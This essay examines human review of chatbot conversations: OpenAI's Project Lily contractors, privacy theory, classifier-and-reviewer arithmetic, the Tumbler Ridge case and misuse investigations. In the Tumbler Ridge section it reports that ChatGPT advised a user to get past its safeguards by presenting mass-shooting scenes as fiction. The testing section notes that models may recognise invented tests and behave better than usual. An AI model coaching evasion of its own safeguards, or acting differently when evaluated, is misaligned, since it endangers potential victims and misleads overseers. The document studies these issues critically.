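The second case concerned text, and the evidence was more direct. On 14 September 2026 Cox published his article about Project Lily, OpenAI's internal name for a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. He had seen leaked guides, the reviewers' Slack channels, and real prompts. OpenAI's comments to reporters about how it filters conversations before contractors receive them confirm the basic arrangement.

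*Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) describes the reviewers' task step by step. Suppose that the woman with the damp flat has left ChatGPT's training setting on, and a reviewer receives her request for a letter to her landlord. The reviewer first reads the request and writes a short summary of what she seems to want, perhaps "a firm letter demanding repairs; user is angry and has asthma". The reviewer then reads four answers, marks at least three passages in each, and explains what is right or wrong with them. Finally, the reviewer scores the answers from 1 (useless) to 7 (could hardly be better).

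If reviewers follow the guide, one request produces at least twelve comments. If each of the four answers gets a different score, the request also gives OpenAI six comparisons, one for each possible pair. Developers commonly use such comparisons to train another model to predict which answer people would prefer, and that model can then score far more answers than any staff could read. This would explain how a few hundred people can affect the way ChatGPT talks to hundreds of millions.

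The reviewers mainly grade the style and tone of ChatGPT's answers. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), they look for condescension, flattery, too many emojis and "AI-speak", and check whether the answer does what the user asked. ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." So if one of the four answers told the tenant "I know what that's like", the reviewer should mark it down, because ChatGPT has had no such experience. Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise check accuracy. Tech Times UK infers that other teams do, and if so, even more people may be reading chats.

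One reviewer called the job "very rote" and said the rules kept changing and often contradicted one another. The job paid more than $50 an hour, which was high for such work.

The first step, summarising what the user wants, matters most for privacy because the reviewer must read the request closely enough to understand it, including anything the user revealed about herself while explaining. A reviewer could check a reply for emojis without paying much attention to the user. Project Lily can't easily drop the first step, because a reviewer can't judge whether a letter is too harsh without knowing what the landlord did.

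### What the reviewers could see, and how many chats they read

The contractors did not see usernames, and OpenAI ran the text through its Privacy Filter first. But they could see whole conversations, with a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. Tech Times UK reports that this summary could contain earlier requests, hobbies, background details and hints about where the person lived.

There is a plausible reason to show reviewers the summary. ChatGPT uses its memories to shape its answers, so a reviewer who doesn't have them might mark down a reply for mentioning the user's asthma when the user had brought it up a month earlier. But the summary also means that users share more than they wrote in the chat. The tenant may have been careful to leave her name and job out of this conversation, but the reviewer could learn from the summary that she teaches at a primary school, is training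 for a marathon and lives in Leeds. These details are difficult for a filter to catch because none of them identifies her on its own, as a phone number would, though together they could.

OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Tech Times UK adds that this happens especially in shorter sessions, which fits OpenAI's warning about its filter. People also write things that filters for identifiers aren't meant to remove, and some ask the chatbot to keep a secret.

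The reports on the leak don't include how many conversations the contractors read or how often the filter missed something, both of which would help a user judge the risk. As a rough guess, if 300 contractors each reviewed 20 prompts a day, spending a little under half an hour on each, they would read 6,000 a day and about 1.5 million in a working year of 250 days. Even if every prompt came from a different user, that would be at most one in 600 of the more than 900 million users each year. On the same assumptions, a filter that left something identifying in 1% of conversations would expose 15,000 of them a year.

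The true figures could be several times higher or lower, but the guess suggests that an individual user's chance of having a chat read by a Lily reviewer is small, while the total number of chats that people read is probably large. OpenAI and its critics could therefore both describe the programme accurately and leave very different impressions. Two ChatGPT users emphasised the total when they filed a proposed class action two days after Cox's article, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

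### What OpenAI had told ChatGPT users

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin writes that OpenAI did not answer. After publication, OpenAI pointed to a help page.

In June 2026, OpenAI already stated on its general help page about consumer data that its staff and "trusted service providers" may access user content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Miranda's claim that OpenAI has never explicitly said that people read chats is therefore too strong. The passage has a clear heading, "Authorized human access to content", though some users may not read that far.

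The wording still gives a poor idea of Project Lily. OpenAI refers to "a limited number of authorized OpenAI personnel, as well as trusted service providers". The limit applies only to OpenAI's own staff, so the sentence allows for hundreds of contractors, although most readers would probably imagine only a few people. Further up the page, OpenAI lists prompts, responses, images and files as examples of the content it may use to improve its models. A user would not guess from this list that the reviewer might also receive a summary of her memories.

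Users deciding whether to share their chats had a more obvious place to look, OpenAI's page "How your data is used to improve model performance", which explains how to opt out. The page doesn't mention human readers, either in the version in OpenAI's help centre on 3 June 2026 or in the version dated 13 March that was still on its policy site on 20 June.

In both versions, under the heading "What the process looks like", OpenAI writes that it retains certain data, takes steps to reduce the personal information in it, and uses it to "better understand user needs and preferences". Elsewhere on the page, it writes that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it". These statements are true, but they would also be true if the process involved no people. For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to its privacy policy, its terms of use and its page for businesses.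 It does not refer them to the general page that has the passage on human access, although that page links to this one.

Between the March and June versions, OpenAI changed "When you share your content with us" to "When you allow your content to be used to train our models". It also added a paragraph about what happens when an opted-out user gives feedback. It seems to have been revising how it described the user's permission that spring, but it still didn't mention the people who would read the chats.

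It is harder to establish what OpenAI changed after Cox's questions. The company's help pages show only how long ago it last edited them, so readers can't see what they said in August. Since at least late October, the general page's passage on human access has ended by asking people not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used". OpenAI edited the page again on 2 December but left the passage unchanged. The warning is the clearest thing OpenAI tells consumers on the subject, but the page doesn't show when OpenAI added it or whether the article had anything to do with it.

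In March, Christakis (2026) found in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* that every provider reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini gave a similar warning in the interface itself, telling users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". OpenAI therefore had a competitor's one-line warning as an example six months before the leak.

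OpenAI can fairly say that it disclosed human review before the article, that contractors did not see usernames, and that users could keep their chats out of model improvement. But its critics can fairly object that a user who read the page explaining this choice and left the setting on agreed to let a model learn from her chats without being told there that a contractor might summarise her quarrel with her landlord. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't know that people read their chats and wouldn't "imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing them. That is one insider's opinion, but the opt-out page would not have informed the users it describes.

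Users who turned the setting off after reading the article protected only their later conversations. OpenAI promises not to train on "new conversations" after a user opts out, but it makes no such promise about earlier ones. Temporary chats are not used to improve models, but users have to choose that option before they start typing.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, the company said this applies to users who have the model-improvement setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. As at OpenAI, turning the setting off does not stop people from reading chats that the safety systems have flagged.

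## Does it matter whether a person or a machine reads a conversation?

If it made no difference whether a person or a machine read a conversation, OpenAI's failure to mention human readers on its opt-out page would be a small fault. The woman with the damp flat knew that a company would receive her message and process it with software, so a contractor reading it too, without learning her surname, would have changed little. Lawyers and philosophers debated this question long before chatbots, mostly in relation to government surveillance, and their answers depend on what they take privacy to be.

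### Privacy as not being read

In December 2005 Americans learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been monitoring US citizens outside the law on foreign intelligence surveillance. Posner (2005), a federal appeals judge, defended the use of computers for such work in a Washington Post article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He argued that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", since "a computer is not a sentient being", and that computers protect privacy by sifting the data first, which keeps most of it from ever reaching an intelligence officer.

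Automated sifting can reduce the number of chatbot conversations that people read. Suppose a company wants to find threats among a million conversations, and its classifier flags one in a thousand. Reviewers read the 1,000 flagged conversations and not the other 999,000. Without the classifier, they would have to read far more to find the same threats.

The law professor Daniel Solove called Posner's argument "startling and troublesome" on his site TeachPrivacy the same day. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself*, agreed that computers aren't sentient, but thought the NSA's programme showed that officials will put everyone under surveillance if they can. The argument was still being used in 2013, when David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, defended bulk scanning of emails by saying that "these computers are not conscious beings", according to Open Rights Group's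 *Automate and chill*.

A 1982 US Defense Department manual counted data as "collected" only once a human analyst had read it. *What Does Privacy Mean Now*, a 2026 essay on emptysqua.re, describes how James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, cited this definition to explain his testimony. He had told a Senate hearing in 2013 that the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans, and Edward Snowden's leaks then showed otherwise. His answer was accurate under the manual's definition, but people who didn't know the manual would have thought the NSA was not gathering the data at all.

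The philosopher Kevin Macnish gives a more careful version in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018). He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and finding it half an hour later on a stranger's table. The stranger tells him, truthfully, that she did not open it. Macnish concludes that he lost control of the diary but lost no privacy, because nobody read it. Philosophers call this the access account of privacy.

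Macnish then varies the story. The stranger might read the diary out of curiosity, hand it back and do nothing more, so the owner loses privacy but suffers no further harm. Or she might leave it shut, guess from the owner's face that it contains a secret, and demand £100,000 to keep quiet. The owner keeps his privacy, but Macnish considers this the greater harm. A Project Lily contractor who reads a chat, rates the reply and forgets it is like the curious stranger.

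Macnish thinks unread data can still do harm. Whoever holds it can gain by reading it, while any harm falls on the person it describes, and she has reason to feel insecure even if nobody ever reads it. AI companies are in the holder's position because they store conversations that are useful for training. But the access account implies that users lose their privacy when a person reviews their conversations, and therefore that human review is what a company most needs to disclose.

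In 2018, Macnish assumed that access meant access by a person, and admitted that he had not considered automated analysis. He wrote that if scanning by software also counted, the agencies had violated privacy on a vast scale even by his own definition. He later argued that access requires an observer who can understand the information. *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security* (Elliott and Soifer, 2022) takes a similar view. Few people mind if a neighbour's cat watches them at home, though they would mind if the neighbour did. Elliott and Soifer argue that people value privacy because they care how others perceive them, and they choose what to reveal to whom. The cat forms no opinion of them, and Elliott and Soifer think AI systems are more like the cat than its owner.

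### Privacy as control

On the rival account, privacy is control over one's information. *Too Much Info* (Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, 2021) defines both positions. Control theorists hold that someone's right to privacy is violated if and only if she involuntarily loses control over unwanted access to personal information about her. Access theorists also require that somebody actually gains access to it.

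The philosopher Adam Moore, whom Mainz and Uhrenfeldt discuss, imagines someone who looks into another person's safe with an X-ray device but, having no short-term memory, immediately forgets what he saw. Moore thinks he has still violated the owner's right, because he crossed a boundary that was hers to control. A company does something similar when it scans a message and discards the result.

Macnish's diary looks like a counterexample to the control account, since its owner lost control of it and yet nothing seems to have gone wrong. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt reply that this depends on what control means. If it means being able to stop anyone who tries to read the diary, the owner doesn't lose control to a stranger who never tries, but does lose it to one who tries and fails by luck. They think the control account explains better what is wrong in the second case.

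Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, also accepts that an unread diary involves no loss of privacy. For Menges, privacy depends on whether the person is the source of any flow of information that does occur. Someone who freely tells a friend about her health problems therefore keeps her privacy. People who post intimate details on a website without fully understanding how it works may lose privacy, because ignorance reduces their control.

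Disclosure matters much more on Menges's view than on the access account. Macnish holds that even willingly showing someone a personal letter slightly reduces one's privacy. For Menges, whether a chatbot user loses any privacy to a reviewer depends partly on whether she understood that a reviewer might read her chats. A company that tells her clearly about its reviewers therefore protects her privacy, even if they read the same chats.

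### Three cases

The tenant's remark that she could kill her landlord shows where the two accounts disagree. Suppose a classifier scores her message, the score falls below the threshold, and the company deletes the score. On the access account, she has lost nothing. A strict control theorist could object that she could not refuse the scan, but she sent the message for software to process, and one more automatic step with no consequences hardly wrongs her. She would have a better complaint if the company kept the score and used it for advertising.

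Now suppose the classifier flags the message and a reviewer opens the conversation. On both accounts, the user loses privacy, at least if she had no idea that this could happen. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, call this "indirect strong access", meaning that software acquires the information and a person comes to understand it through the software. Posner's defence of the scan does not extend to the reviewer's reading.

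Removing the user's name would help. Elliott and Soifer compare anonymity to a woman who has to go out in public with only a small towel and may do best to wrap it round her head. Anonymity protects the user only while nobody can connect the rest of the conversation to her. Someone rating ChatGPT's tone may often be unable to make that connection. This is less likely for a safety reviewer, who needs the history of the account.

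Whether a flag justifies opening a user's chat depends on how often such flags turn out to be right, which a company can measure. The classifier doesn't have to understand the chat, just as a smoke alarm is a good reason to open a door even though it understands nothing about fire. Müller (2007), in *Privacy Concerns in Data Mining*, argues instead that access by machines cannot justify looking at further information, because the analysis must be done by people or by machines that understand. On that view, a flag from a classifier that understands nothing seems a poor reason to read the chat, and if the classifier does understand, the scan itself raises a privacy concern.

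Finally, suppose a model reads her message, closes her account and sends a report to the police, and nobody at the company looks at any of it. On the access account of privacy, the first person to reduce her privacy is the officer who opens the report. If the model had only closed her account, she would have lost no privacy. The company could truthfully promise that its staff never read users' chats.

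She would still be worse off than if a reviewer had read about the damp and the asthma and dismissed the flag. Elliott and Soifer deal with such cases by separating privacy from what they call security interests, meaning people's interest in not being harmed by what others do with their information. In an example they take from Macnish, a robot detects that someone has broken a law and starts legal action without any person forming an opinion of the offender. They also point out that platforms suspend accounts without explaining more than that the terms were breached, so people can't learn what the system concluded about them.

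Control theorists can describe the same wrong without a separate category, because Moore's definition covers how others use a person's information as well as who sees it. Under either description, a promise that no human reads her chats would not protect her here. A human reader might protect her, which is one reason companies have people review what a classifier flags before referring a user to the police.

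### What users think

The clearest comparison of human and machine review comes from smart speakers. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, 2019) surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google devices in February 2019, two months before Bloomberg's report on Alexa. A browser extension played each participant up to five randomly chosen recordings from their own household. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for a computer program, or a human working for the company, to analyse the recording for quality control.

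Owners rated human review unacceptable for 31.3% of the recordings and computer processing unacceptable for 15.3%, a statistically significant difference. Many of the recordings were requests for music or commands to change the volume, and 14.9% contained only the wake word. People might well mind more if a stranger read what they had told a chatbot about their health.

The sample probably understates the objections too. The researchers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and required participants to install the extension, which may have put off the most cautious people. Most participants also had no way of knowing that human review was already happening. One wrote, "I still don't know if anyone reviews them".

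Another result from the same survey counts against the access account as a description of what people care about. Participants rated 48.7% of the recordings as unacceptable for the company to use for its own promotional offers, and 64.6% as unacceptable to use for other companies' offers. They objected to these uses more often than to review by a person, even though software can target advertisements without anyone listening. Their answers were largely the same when the company would use only a transcript.

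The evidence for chatbots is less direct. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the US. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, but 47.0% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35.3% their personal finances. Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their conversations. The scenarios varied in the recipient, its location, the purpose, which conversations it received, whether the user had consented, and whether the sender had anonymised the chats and removed personal details.

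Only consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made a detectable difference; the type of recipient (a hospital, an insurer or a technology company) did not. This fits the control account, but it doesn't show that users are indifferent to human readers. The scenarios never specified whether a person or a program would read the chats, so participants may have pictured people reading them every time.

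*Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues, which found that few participants used chatbots' privacy controls and that many misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do. On Menges's account, such mistakes reduce users' control even when they have chosen the right options.

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support. One liked the chatbot's neutrality because therapists had "brought their own baggage" to her sessions. Interviewees also worried about how outsiders might perceive them, which is close to the interest Elliott and Soifer say privacy protects. The interviews suggest that some users like chatbots partly because no human is listening, but the sample is too small to show how common this is.

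### Kind, degree and expectation

A simple classifier differs in kind from a human reader. It produces a score, and nobody learns anything new about the tenant. This distinction is harder to maintain for a large language model, which, unlike the cat in Elliott and Soifer's comparison, can summarise what a tenant wants from her landlord. They published that comparison in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Register and colleagues consider two tests for whether an AI system's own reading reduces privacy. If understanding the information is enough, they think AI agents may pass relatively soon. If conscious experience is necessary, that is perhaps less likely, though not impossible.

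Even if a model understood a user perfectly, being read by a person would still differ in some ways from being read by a machine. A contractor might live in her town, remember her story or tell a friend, and Google's reviewers could look up the people they heard. But software can read every conversation on the service, while reviewers read a small fraction, so a user who fears profiling or an unjust ban has more to fear from software. An honest company would have to tell her about automatic decisions as well as human readers.

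Users' expectations matter on either account of privacy, because people decide what to type partly by who they think will read it. Register and colleagues cite early evidence that people may disclose more to AI systems than to other humans. If so, a company that hides its use of human reviewers can show them things that users would not have told a stranger. It is a separate question whether the law treats human review as a material fact, meaning one likely to affect a customer's decision.

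A company that advertises its processing as automatic can't easily argue that it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine reads a conversation, because customers find the word "automatic" reassuring only if they think a human reader would be worse.

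## Why does safety work still need people to read conversations?

If users would rather have a machine than a person read their conversations, companies have a reason to automate safety monitoring. OpenAI automates most of it, but people still decide which users to report to the police. Real threats are so rare that even a very accurate classifier mostly flags harmless people, so a person has to check the flagged cases to avoid sending police to harmless people's homes.

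### How OpenAI handles a threat

OpenAI described its procedure for threats to others in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). Gizmodo noted that the post came amid press reports of violence linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Conversations in which a user was planning to harm others went to "specialized pipelines", in effect a separate queue for a small team trained on the company's rules. OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

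In a longer account published in April 2026, OpenAI wrote "we notify law enforcement" where it had earlier written "may refer". Before a referral, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI also tries to close banned users' other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal against a ban.

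Software takes some milder measures by itself. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026). If the software mistakes a crime writer for such a person, the writer may lose an afternoon's work, which is much easier to put right than a police visit.

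OpenAI handles cases of possible self-harm differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring them to the police, out of respect for users' privacy and "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that OpenAI added in May 2026. A user nominates a friend, relative or carer, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may notify her contact and suggests ways she could start a conversation with them. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no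 details from the chat.

Trusted Contact shows that a company can tell users about human review before it happens without making the safeguard useless. Users learn from the announcement that trained people will look at their case, they choose who hears about it, and they can remove the contact at any time. OpenAI has a good reason not to warn someone who is threatening others, since an attacker who knew that a reviewer was about to open the chat could move to another service. But this reason doesn't apply after a reviewer has dismissed a flag as harmless. OpenAI says it makes clear to banned users that they have crossed a line, but its account of the process doesn't mention notifying people whose flags it dismisses, so the woman with the damp flat would probably never learn that anyone had read her letter.

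### The arithmetic of rare threats

A calculation with invented figures illustrates why OpenAI uses both software and people. Suppose people have one billion conversations with a chatbot in a week, and 1,000 of those conversations contain a real threat. The total is plausible, since The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had nearly a billion weekly users. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, and that a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag.

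| | Real threats | Harmless conversations | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | about 83 million hours |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | about 1,000,000 | about 83,000 hours |
| Kept by a second automated check | 810 | about 10,000 | about 900 hours |

With the classifier alone, the company would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers, who would find about one real threat in every 1,100 conversations they opened. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are so many harmless conversations that these false alarms far outnumber the real threats it catches. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag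 more healthy people than sick ones. The threats in this illustration are a hundred times rarer than that disease.

The last row assumes that a second program, perhaps a slower and more capable model, rechecks the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the real threats and 1% of the false alarms. The company needs only about 23 reviewers, and one in 13 of the conversations they read contains a real threat. The classifier missed 100 of the 1,000 real threats and the second check discarded another 90, so nobody will read those 190. Lower thresholds would catch more of them, but the company would need more reviewers.

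Adding a third program would not remove the need for reviewers. If it were as good as the second, it would leave 729 real threats and about 100 false alarms a week. A company that automatically reported all of these to the police would send officers after about 100 harmless people a week, or more than 5,000 a year. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the third program makes different mistakes from the other two. A passage from a crime novel that has fooled two programs will probably fool a third, but a person is more likely to notice that the same user asked for help with the novel the day before.

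Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudged 5% of the conversations in the last row, they would pass on about 500 harmless users along with about 770 dangerous ones. This is a good reason for the deeper investigation that OpenAI adds before it calls the police.

It is also hard to find out how many threats the software misses. In the illustration, the 100 threats the classifier missed are scattered among 999 million other conversations, so a reviewer choosing conversations at random would have to read about ten million to find one. Companies are therefore more likely to learn of missed threats from the police or the news.

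Software is getting better at understanding context, the part of safety work that OpenAI says it needs people for. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can consider them in later chats. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, ChatGPT's updated handling of context improved its rate of safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, but by 16% when the danger was to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so a mistaken note could still follow someone from one chat to the next.

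A model that can read a user's whole history in seconds may soon judge it as well as a person who has five minutes to review it, if it can't already. The company would still need people to read some of the cases, because otherwise it would have no independent check on the model's judgments.

Some safety monitoring depends less on interpretation. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its page *Trust & transparency*. Hash-matching can recognise a known illegal image whatever the user says about it. Threats have no equivalent, because a stalker who means harm and a tenant who is only angry can type the same sentence.

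Rijo reported more than 200 police referrals for the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week, far fewer than the 810 real threats in the illustration. Real threats may be much rarer than one in a million conversations, or OpenAI may refer only the most alarming of them. Its software may also miss many threats. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many conversations the software flagged and how many of those the reviewers dismissed. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027.

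Suicide is a far more common subject than violence against others. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share still holds with a billion users, it means 1.5 million people a week, and spending five minutes on each would take reviewers 125,000 hours. OpenAI's software responds to nearly all of these users, for example by showing a crisis line's number. Staff cannot keep up even with the messages that reach them, according to the Pulitzer Center article on OpenAI's reviewers.

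### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged her account and its staff reviewed it, two months before the company publicly described its queue for threats. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided not to. The company concluded that her activity did not meet its standard at the time, which required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and it banned the account without notifying anyone.

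On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. At least 25 other people were wounded. When her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. Its system for catching banned users who return had not detected the new account.

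Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and complained after the 24 February meeting that it had brought no new safety measures, according to reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*. Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user could meet them without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags violence.

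The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. If OpenAI had adopted the criteria by then, it had a closed case that met its own standard for calling the police. O'Leary doesn't mention any attempt to apply the new criteria to accounts OpenAI had already banned. Such a check would have meant rereading those users' chats, but it might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar's account to the police before the attack.

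OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Days later the company published its long account of how it handles threats. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out that the account did not mention Tumbler Ridge. Families of the victims sued OpenAI, and the government of British Columbia did too in September. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). On 3 December a judge in California ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). People outside OpenAI may then be able to see more of what its reviewers saw.

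The software and the reviewers found the right account, and some of the staff understood what they were reading, though the case is often described as a failure of human review. The failures came afterwards, when managers applied a strict rule and the software did not recognise a returning user. Having people at the end of the process meant that someone could object, but those who did had no power to act. A program applying the same rule might well have reached the same decision, with no one to object.

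The worried employees' judgement is harder to assess. The public knows about this account because its owner went on to kill. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts alarmed its staff that year, or how many of those accounts' owners never hurt anyone. If there were hundreds, calling the police whenever some reviewers were worried would have sent officers to many harmless people. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a tip in June 2025, eight months before the attack.

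Mother Jones reported, according to CP24, that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards by presenting scenes of mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The same framing could also mislead a human reviewer, because fiction is one of the best reasons to dismiss a flagged conversation.

In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and his messages soon turned to plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI. In May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office. An officer there thought they read like rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, according to *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The woman had kept screenshots of his threats to her. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received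 eight years' probation.

The police had the woman's screenshots as well as the man's chats, so this referral was evidently not a false alarm. It is less clear whether it prevented a murder. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he told ChatGPT he owned several guns, but his lawyer said he had none. He had also written that he would kill her by the end of the month, but the sheriff's office did not receive his messages until May. Successful referrals are difficult to count because the violence they prevent never happens.

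### Investigating misuse and building tests

Red-team review is a different reason for people to read conversations, and OpenAI publishes some of what its investigators find in threat reports. In February 2026 it reported that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and that ChatGPT had refused. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI also said the user had asked for help editing status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI could hardly have described these requests in such detail unless someone had read them.

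A classifier would have difficulty detecting much of this material because the individual requests are innocuous. Editing a status report breaks no rule unless the report concerns a covert operation. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August, the evidence included copied academic work on a website and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. An investigator has to connect the chats with what the users were doing elsewhere. Tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which summarise conversations in bulk without showing them to staff, may reveal that a kind of misuse is spreading, but investigators need to look at the accounts to find out who is behind it.

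Investigators also tend to find only the problems they have been told to look for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that when users began to lose touch with reality during long conversations, OpenAI was checking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation but not yet for psychological distress. A classifier for distress would have needed examples of it, and someone first had to notice such conversations.

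Once staff know about a problem, they can build tests for it. In OpenAI's production evaluations, a program removes the chatbot's last reply from a real past conversation, has a new model write another one, and then grades the result. This lets OpenAI see how a model would have behaved with real users before releasing it. Invented tests predict this less reliably, partly because models can sometimes recognise them and behave better than usual.

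Software does most of the reading in such tests, but people have to decide what counts as a bad reply. For its work on mental health, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies by its models. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A program trained on their grades can't resolve those disagreements.

Users can't easily tell whether their own conversations are used in this work. OpenAI says it uses "data from real-world conversations" to find out where risks emerge, and that one set of difficult tests is "based on real-world scenarios". These phrases could describe a psychiatrist reading a user's account of her breakdown, or a program counting how often such accounts occur. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the replies that clinicians graded came from real chats. Its tests of safety summaries, by contrast, used conversations "designed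 to emulate high-risk situations", which suggests that someone wrote them for the tests.

Users generally learn less about red-team review than about safety monitoring. OpenAI announces bans in its threat reports, but not investigations that cleared the user. Someone whose account briefly looked like part of a Russian network would have no reason to suspect that an investigator had read her chats.

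### The case against human readers

The argument for human review assumes that reviewers are reasonably accurate, that they can do the job without harm to themselves or users, and that people will keep confiding in a service they know has reviewers. There are reasons to doubt each assumption.

Reviewers' errors can do more damage than the software's because OpenAI leaves the most important decisions to reviewers. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a case can leave a dangerous person unreported, and one who wrongly refers a case to the police can bring armed officers to someone's home. Users can appeal an unjustified ban, but an appeal can't undo a police visit. A tired reviewer with a long queue may also start agreeing with the software by default, or dismissing its flags because most of them are wrong. In either case, the reviewer would no longer be checking the software's work.

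Reading the material can also harm the reviewers. Workers in Kenya who labelled text to make OpenAI's models safer described this in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst, said that repeatedly reading explicit passages had given him insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and that his wife had left him. He and his colleague Richard Mathenge found the counselling insufficient. Their work preceded ChatGPT's release, so they were not reading its users' conversations, but safety reviewers face some of the same subjects.

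Better software reduces the number of people needed for this work but makes it worse for those who remain. In the illustration, a reviewer reading everything the classifier flagged would find a real threat about once every 93 hours of work, while one reading only what was still flagged after the second automated check would find one about every 67 minutes. A company that cuts its review team to save money and protect users' privacy should therefore expect to spend more on each reviewer's welfare.

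Reviewers can also misuse their access to conversations. OpenAI says that its reviewers have a duty of confidentiality. Amazon's reviewers presumably had such a duty too, and still shared clips of Alexa users in an internal chatroom. The contractors who exposed Project Lily had a good reason to let a journalist see real prompts, but the users who wrote them had no say. Safety reviewers may hold more dangerous information than either group, since they know what someone has threatened or confessed and can often trace the account. This risk is lower if the team is small and someone checks a log of every access.

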